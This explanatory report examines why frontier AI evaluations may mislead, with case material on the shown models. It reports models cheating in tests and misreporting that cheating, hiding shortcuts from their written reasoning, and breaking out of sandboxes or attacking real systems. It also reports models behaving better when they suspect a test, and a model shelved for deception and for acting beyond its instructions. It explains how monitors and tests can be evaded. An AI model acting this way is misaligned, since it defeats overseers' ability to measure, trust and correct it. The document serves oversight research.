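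The method may not work so well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Taylor and colleagues built sandbagging into their models directly, used a single base model, and chose tasks with clear right answers. A model that reasoned about its strategy might resist the training, or it might be easier to catch because it wrote the strategy down. The method also needs someone who knows a right answer. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply one for an ability that people lack, such as finding a kind of software flaw that no expert has thought of.

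There is little evidence so far that sandbagging has distorted real evaluations. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search of AISI's past test runs, across many models and tasks, that found no sandbagging. It did find some evaluation awareness and some "soft refusals". But the search was for overt signs, and the two-team experiment suggests that skilled sandbagging leaves few.

### What a thousand clean trials show

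Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To establish at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

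The same arithmetic applies to rare successes at a dangerous task. If an agent fails a simulated attack in all ten of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. An attacker who ran 20 copies at that rate would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success. Ten failures in a row therefore cannot rule out a success rate high enough for a criminal with a modest budget.

Real trials are rarely independent either. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and makes ten small variations of each, the model may respond similarly to all ten. The 1,000 trials could provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, which would raise the limit from 0.3% to about 3%. The calculation also covers only situations like those in the test, so it doesn't apply when a user does something the tester never imagined.

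*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model handles billions of requests a day. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Researchers can make this estimate by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or by using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. A prompt that produced a harmless answer may have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one.

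Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest chances. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, once n is large,

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

They find the constants C and k by fitting the formula to the ten riskiest prompts in the test, then use it to predict what would happen with many more prompts.

Suppose, for illustration, that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts has cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will cut it by a third again, to about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. A tester who tried each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

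When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also gave a model many different instructions about its job and personality, then asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

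A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and about a third of the misuse forecasts in their wider tests were too low. The largest deployment they simulated was only 1,000 times the size of the test, so anyone forecasting for billions of requests would have to assume that the pattern continues. They also assumed that later prompts would resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The method suits short answers better than agents, since running the same day-long task hundreds of times would be extremely expensive. Still, developers can use it to anticipate a failure that nobody has seen yet, which they cannot do with a simple count.

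### Cheating and errors in both directions

Most of these problems make a model look less capable than it is, but cheating can make it look more capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI found that every model tried to cheat on its capture-the-flag tasks at least some of the time, although none had been prompted to.

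More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal. In one case, a set-up error had made the task impossible, and the model used a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was not a reliable check. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence, since it often did not discuss the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

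AISI also has people check the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and it knows of no successful cheating by a model in those results. That is reassuring about the published scores, but checking by hand is slow, and AISI's count would leave out any cheating that both the automated monitor and the human readers missed.

Even when testers know that a model cheated, they may have no good way to score the cheating. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

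Errors in opposite directions can also mask each other. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and records 40 successes. Ten of those successes came from undetected cheating on tasks it could not have solved honestly, and it failed 15 other tasks that it would have solved with a larger token budget. Its true score is 45, so the reported 40 is nearly right, but only by luck. A tester who found the cheating but left the budget unchanged would report 30, which is further from the truth.

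The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be, and calls this the "evaluation gap". Tests often overstate how useful models are in practice, because real work is messier than a benchmark, but they could also fail to detect dangerous abilities. Both can be true of the same model, because an average score on a fixed set of tasks doesn't measure either usefulness or danger. Usefulness depends on how well the model does for ordinary users, while danger depends on the best result that a determined person, or the system itself, can get from it.

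Few specialists now dispute that the gap exists. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that it needs to be closed soon. The researchers, officials and company staff who agreed on safety research priorities in Singapore in 2026 went further, judging that current tests cannot yet rule out any given harmful ability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour a test finds is usually only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. Their position is close to Barnett and Thiergart's, but they are a much broader group that includes people from the companies whose models are being tested.

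In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. A company that says its model cannot carry out a particular cyberattack would have to state how many tokens the model could use in testing and whether its score was still rising when it reached that limit.

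## Whether behaviour under evaluation predicts behaviour in use

If a developer publishes its token limits, outsiders can judge whether it tested a model's abilities hard enough. It is harder to judge the third premise of the safety argument, that a system behaves under evaluation as it will in use. This premise matters most for propensity evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model would break into a network unprompted. The tester has to infer how the model behaves when unobserved from how it behaves when observed. The premise matters less when testing whether a model can break into a network, because that test only requires the model to try. Unless the model is sandbagging, it hardly matters whether it knows about the test.

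### Noticing, saying, changing and deceiving

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is, or may be, under evaluation. Discussions of it often confuse noticing an evaluation, mentioning it, changing behaviour because of it, and changing behaviour specifically to hide what the system usually does. The last two differ because a driver, for example, may slow down for a speed camera without meaning to hide a habit of speeding.

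| What the model does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Notices the test | It tells tests from real use better than chance when asked, or activity inside the network differs reliably between the two |
| Says so | Its answer or written reasoning mentions a test |
| Behaves differently because of it | Its behaviour changes when researchers change only its belief about being tested |
| Does so in order to deceive | The change depends on what testers would do with the result, and the model's reasoning or internal activity links the two |

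A model's mentions of being tested are the easiest sign of awareness to count, but they are a poor guide to whether it noticed the test or behaved differently as a result. A model can notice a test without saying so, or mention it and then act as it would have anyway. Comparing runs in which a model voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not doesn't settle whether the suspicion changed its behaviour, because an outlandish scenario can cause both suspicion and caution.

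Showing that a model is being deceptive takes still more evidence. A model might behave well in a test only because the scenario resembles its safety training, where good behaviour earned a high score. The test would then be a bad predictor of behaviour in use, even though the model didn't intend to mislead anyone. A tester could look for intent by varying the stakes, for example by telling the model in some runs that a bad result will lead to retraining and in others that nobody will use the result. If the model behaves well only when it expects a bad result to lead to retraining, and its reasoning links its behaviour to that prospect, deception becomes a much better explanation.

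Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks the people in a scenario are not real may be more willing to attack them, as Claude Mythos 5 was in the 2026 incidents. So a high rate of awareness does not by itself show whether a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in use.

### How often models notice

The best-known study of whether models notice they are being tested is by Needham and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly among tests and real use, in both chat and agent tasks. They then asked models how likely each transcript was to come from a test.

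The best model at telling tests from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83. This means that, given one random test and one random piece of real use, it rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. Both people and models classified agent tasks more accurately than chats.

Those models are now more than a year old, and current models could probably score well above 0.83. But the study asked the question directly, and a model that can answer it when asked may never consider it while working.

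Testers may still detect bad behaviour in a model that recognises only some tests. If a model recognises 80% of tests, it has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of recognising all of ten independent ones. But tests are rarely independent, and a model that recognises one may recognise all ten. A model could also behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, and misbehave only when it was more confident that it wasn't.

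Unprompted awareness has risen as well. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put it at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the program that would grade them and reasoned about what it would reward. This is unsurprising, since knowing how the scoring works often helps a model score well.

By late 2025, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with outside assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". According to Ivanov, Apollo could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment and gave the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason.

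OpenAI has reached a similar view. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post by Apollo and OpenAI researchers, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) accept that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, including tests of OpenAI's o3. They also worry that it could lead later models to, for example, feign good values during training or get round oversight inside a company. They want to study the behaviour now, while researchers can still examine it directly in current models.

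### What happens when researchers suppress awareness

To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, developers can alter it inside the network. While a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h. In a common method, researchers average these lists over many test-like texts, average them again over ordinary texts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, v, is roughly the direction in which the numbers move when a text looks like a test. During a new run, they replace h with

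h′ = h − αv

where α sets how hard they push. The prompt and the task stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the intervention.

In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse when it had less sense of being tested, and deception rose more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Hobbhahn reports from other work that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

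These experiments are the best evidence that awareness of being tested makes some models look safer than they are, but they don't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. The direction v may also represent more than the idea of a test. A scenario in which an agent could secretly copy its own weights looks like a test partly because it is so alarming, so suppressing v might make the model less alert to danger in general. For comparison, pushing h by the same amount in random directions shows how much of the change comes from merely disturbing the network.

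Anthropic also examined activity inside Mythos Preview and found that the model considered the possibility of a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings. Explicit comments about testing were about 30% more common than in Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them. The clear cases came mainly from extreme scenarios in which anyone might suspect a test, such as one where the model learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it.

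Later models have not reversed the trend. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated, which it did not always put into words, and that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed such awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

The November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2 show how these problems make a good score hard to interpret. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

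That is a very large improvement on Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

In one of AISI's tests before release, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's figure for the model's awareness of being evaluated is much lower, at 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

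Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each of Anthropic's audit transcripts, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that internal signs of awareness appear to connect to a concrete choice the model made. It is therefore closer to a measure of changed behaviour, while the 96% concerns whether the model considered at all that it might be under evaluation. A model could easily consider this in nearly every run but change its behaviour in fewer than half.

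A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Assume the worst, that the model never breaks out of the sandbox when awareness affects its choices. If awareness does so in a share a of scenarios, and the rate in the other scenarios is r, the measured rate is (1 − a) × r. With a measured rate of 3.1%:

- if a is 43%, r is 3.1% / 0.57, or about 5.4%
- if a is 96%, r is 3.1% / 0.04, or about 78%

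If the share were 43%, Mythos 5.2 would still be far better than Mythos 5 even if its behaviour changed completely, but at 96% the sandbox test would rule out very little. Nobody has published either share for the sandbox scenarios, so these are illustrations and not estimates. The comparison with Opus 5.5 doesn't help, because that model's slightly lower awareness and slightly higher rate of misbehaviour would fit both explanations.

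cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reported how common awareness was but gave little or no estimate of its effect, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair, especially as the company had published suppression results for earlier models. Knowing that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts is not much use without knowing whether the choice was better or worse than it would otherwise have been.

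Anthropic and AISI both investigated Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during AISI's test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

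Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The drop from 39% to about 3% probably reflects some real improvement, since Mythos 5 was also well aware of being tested and misbehaved anyway. It is much less certain how much of the drop would carry over to ordinary work.

### How much a pass is worth

An invented example shows how awareness weakens a clean result. Out of 1,000 AI systems, 100 are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm, so all 900 safe systems pass, along with 10 dangerous ones. The chance that a system that passed is dangerous is

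10 / (10 + 900) ≈ 1.1%

If the dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them, 80 will pass. The chance becomes

80 / (80 + 900) ≈ 8.2%

The risk before the test was 10%. A pass cuts that risk by a factor of nine if the test works, but barely changes it if awareness has spoiled the test. If the tester considers the two cases equally likely, an average of 45 dangerous systems pass, and the risk after a pass is about 4.8%.

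Repeating the test may not help. Three independent tests that each catch 20% of dangerous systems would let through about 51 of the 100, which would reduce the remaining risk to 5.4%. But if the systems recognise all three tests by the same clue, the same 80 pass every time and the risk stays at 8.2%.

Awareness has this effect only if dangerous systems act on it, since a safe system passes whether or not it recognises the test. The example also shows why a failure remains informative when a pass does not. The example has no false alarms, so every system that fails is dangerous, even if many other dangerous systems pass. Real tests do raise false alarms, because a model may do something in an obvious simulation that it would not do elsewhere. But testers can investigate a failure, while a misleading pass gives them nothing to investigate.

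### What written reasoning can show

Testers who want to know why a model behaved well usually start with its written reasoning, which can mislead them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

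A model penalised for reasoning that mentioned a shortcut could avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

If a developer penalised a model for writing "this looks like a test", such comments would probably become rarer whether or not the model still recognised tests. Hobbhahn doubts that there is a clear way to reduce this awareness without the risk of merely making it less visible. A low rate of comments is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested, and a fall in the rate after training is even weaker evidence. Comments that do appear are more useful, because when a model writes that it is under evaluation and then changes its plan, the tester at least knows what to investigate.

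A model can also reason differently when it knows it is being observed. According to the Chinese report on AISI's findings, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them about a monitor. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

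### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real work. Testers can replace implausible company names, add the clutter of a real file system and make opportunities to misbehave less convenient. They can then mix the scenarios with real transcripts and check whether a model can tell them apart, as Needham and colleagues did.

Making test scenarios more convincing is worthwhile, but a tester who keeps revising a scenario until the model stops mentioning a test may end up with one that the model still recognises as a test without saying so. Checking the model's internal activity as well as its text reduces that risk. Better models will probably also notice smaller clues, so a scenario that is convincing this year may not be next year.

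Realism also has a practical limit. The AISI and Anthropic tests that reached the open internet were very realistic because parts of their surroundings were real, but this meant they affected people outside the tests. The worst outcomes can't be tested this way, because no responsible tester can give a model a real chance to take control of a power grid, for example.

Experts disagree about how much staged temptations, often called honeypots, can show about a model's behaviour in use. AISI found this to be one of the main disputes when it interviewed 25 specialists from companies, governments, universities and non-profits about oversight. A model may misbehave in a honeypot because the situation is artificial, or behave well because the test is obvious. Honeypots still seem worth running because they find failures, but passes deserve much less weight.

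### Tests built from real use

Another approach uses records of what people have asked a model to do. With users' permission and identifying details removed, a tester can give a new model the first half of a real task and let it continue. The first half contains few signs of a test because the user wasn't writing one.

Testing a new model on records of past use works best for chats and short tasks. If an agent sends a command that the original agent did not, the records contain no reply to it, so someone has to supply a plausible one, and the test becomes a simulation again. Old records also show only what people asked of a weaker model, and users tend to give a stronger one harder jobs and more access. Outside evaluators would need companies to share the records.

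The situations that matter most are also rare in ordinary use. If one session in a million gives an agent a real opportunity to escape its developer's control, a sample of 100,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including even one. Finding no misbehaviour in that sample would be good evidence that the agent is honest in everyday use, but hardly any evidence about whether it would try to escape. Testers could search the records for unusual sessions, such as those in which an agent had an administrator's password, and test those more heavily.

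### Looking inside the model

Researchers can use interpretability to test a model without fooling it. They can let it recognise the test, then suppress or strengthen that recognition and see whether its behaviour changes. If it behaves the same either way, its awareness of the test matters much less. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages it by asking the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

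It is better to aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested than for one that can't tell, since a capable model will probably learn what tests look like from its training data. Checking for consistent behaviour takes many runs. A tester would need about 750 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 3% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. That is manageable for a ten-minute scenario but very expensive for one that lasts a day.

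The method also depends on finding the right internal signal. If a model represents the idea of a test in several ways, suppressing one may leave the others working, and researchers could wrongly conclude that recognising a test does not change the model's behaviour. Researchers can check their tools on models they have trained to behave differently in tests, though a model that learned to do this by itself might represent the idea of a test differently. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

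### Learning from incidents

Incidents avoid part of the problem because they involve real systems and real people. They can reveal things a planned evaluation missed, and investigators can then change one detail at a time to find the cause.

To investigate Mythos 5's attack on the software project, AISI rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. In many situations it attacked even though, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

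This fits the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in its own incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice seems right, because a model that can convince itself that real people are simulated could do so outside a test too. Some harmless behaviour in obvious simulations will then count against a model, but a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed attack.

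Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is a parallel analysis published on the same day. Having two groups examine the same event makes it easier to see which conclusions depend on interpretation, such as the disputed explanation for the newer models' better behaviour.

In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low because disclosures about what models had done during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. But investigators can study only the incidents that someone notices, and successful deceptions are among the least likely to be noticed. When investigators rebuild an incident to test a newer model, the model may recognise the test, especially if its training data includes descriptions of the original incident.

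## How evaluation results lead to decisions

The safety argument's fourth premise is that evaluation results change decisions. Even a perfect evaluation makes nobody safer if the developer would have released the model whatever the results. The evidence on this premise consists of companies' written policies, a handful of their known decisions, and the terms on which they let outsiders check their work.

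### From threshold to protection

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In a typical framework, the developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and sets the level of ability at which the danger would become serious. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches that level, the developer adds protections, such as filters and tighter security for the weights, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, notes that this judgement depends partly on where the developer will deploy the model and on the wider risk landscape. Two companies with the same test result could therefore reach different decisions.

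Some of the twelve frameworks lack parts of this process. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability, although a threshold is of little use if testers do not look hard for the ability it covers.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open up a new kind of route to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

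GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold, because of its hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the threshold and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because Astra's training data might have included the flaws used in that benchmark, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts also assessed the model by hand. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model that month.

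This process contributed to delays at OpenAI. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release and a delay of its largest planned training run until 28 August. But OpenAI attributes these delays to both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results, so they do not show that the test results alone would have been enough.

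The last step was also a matter of judgement, because no figure defines "sufficiently". In a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. Without a stated threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have been too low.

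### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in December 2025 were similar in outline.

| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; AI research; harmful manipulation; misalignment |
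| Effect of reaching a threshold | Stronger standards for security and deployment | Safeguards before release, and during development if Critical | Safeguards, and a review before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to sell it. Boards and outside reviewers can apply some pressure, but they do not normally make the decision under these frameworks.

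Each company has loosened some commitments or tightened others. Anthropic used to promise to hold a model back if the required safeguards were not ready. It dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones set the pace. In return, it committed to publishing regular risk reports. Its August 2026 report listed new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. A company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it may be correcting a poor definition or avoiding an awkward result, and outsiders often can't tell which.

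OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger in 2025. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies had similar clauses, one careless release could lower standards at all of them. Since August 2026, OpenAI has tightened its rules on monitoring and internal use, and it plans to include them in a new version of its framework. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 added the threshold for harmful manipulation and extended some reviews to large-scale internal use.

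### Safety cases

Under a threshold system, a developer can meet every requirement on its list and still leave a large risk that the list does not cover. A safety case is stricter because it has to cover the total risk, and critics can challenge each step of the argument.

Suppose a company wants its own staff to use a new coding agent, and has to show that the chance of the agent causing a catastrophe this year is below 1 in 1,000. It makes two claims:

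- The chance that the agent has harmful aims is at most 2%, because several audits found none.
- If it does have such aims, monitors and restricted access would fail to stop it at most 4% of the time, because that is how often a red team got past them.

The product is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.0008, which is below the limit of 0.001, so the case succeeds. But the 4% has to hold for an agent whose harmful aims several audits have already failed to detect. Such an agent is probably better at avoiding detection than the red team was. If it would get past the monitors 30% of the time, the risk is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.006, which is six times the limit.

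Anthropic's August risk report bases its argument about catastrophic misalignment on eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects its behaviour generally. The company considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known faults, or from unknown ones that appear only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent one from an unnoticed general fault. The lower confidence is right, because safeguards are least dependable where audits have already failed. The report also includes a review by Claude, although Claude is the system being assessed.

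A safety case can also fail because its writers lack relevant evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed it. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, but nobody at either organisation knew. Anthropic discovered the incident in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The break-in was clearly relevant to the report's conclusion, though it might not have changed it.

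OpenAI also wants to move towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a distant aim, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. AI developers may have only a few weeks' experience with a model, whereas aircraft engineers can draw on decades of records of how a part fails.

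### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published those guidelines, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

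OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of an alignment test stopping a commercial release. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so OpenAI had a strong reason to release it. The tests measured the model's behavior as well as its capabilities. If the company had relied on capability thresholds alone, the model could have passed with much the same safeguards as its predecessor.

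OpenAI gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 than it might seem. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. A harder test of the premise would be a company shelving its only competitive model while a rival was ahead. It is also difficult to tell how close GPT-6.1 came to release without knowing what standard it had to meet.

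### Findings that changed little

A single cancelled model is weak evidence of how companies usually respond to bad results. The best evidence is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published at Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

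The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

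The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, since a company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluators. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share with no response would be 43%. Some findings may also have needed no separate fix because the company was about to replace the model. But nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation applies. This matters because the fourth premise is supposed to give outsiders a reason to trust a release.

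A company can also act on its own finding but fail to carry out the decision everywhere. Constantin reported one such case, an 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters.

### Use before evaluation is complete

Most frameworks were developed around the decision to release a model, but a model can do harm before that. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted to reporters that nobody was monitoring the research model behind most of the break-in because the company had underestimated what the model could do (covered by Constantin). OpenAI needed the evaluation to learn how capable the model was, but had to guess this when choosing protections for the evaluation.

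Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research concludes that testing should start during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted in July 2026.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. According to the company, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI also monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

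A rule that makes stopping a training run the default is stronger than most commitments about release, because staff can pause the run without proving that something is wrong. Release decisions usually have no such default, so when the evidence is uncertain, the company can do what it already preferred.

Anthropic's August risk report also describes a review process before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring. These reviews could prevent a repeat of what happened in July, but they are even harder for the public to check than reviews before a release, because there is no product that would let customers see how the model behaves.

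### Testers' time, access and right to publish

Outside testers can check a company's conclusions only if they have enough time and access. According to Axios, some testers get less time with new models than they used to, and several groups may have to share one connection with a usage limit, so they reach the limit before finishing a large test.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside access into three levels.

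| Level | What testers get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They send inputs and read outputs, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | They also see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | They have full access to the internals, can train the model further, and receive comprehensive information | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

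Access levels matter because several of the best checks need more than AL1. Testers who can only send a model questions cannot suppress its awareness of being tested or briefly train it to reveal hidden ability. Testing time also varies. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments take more than 20 working days.

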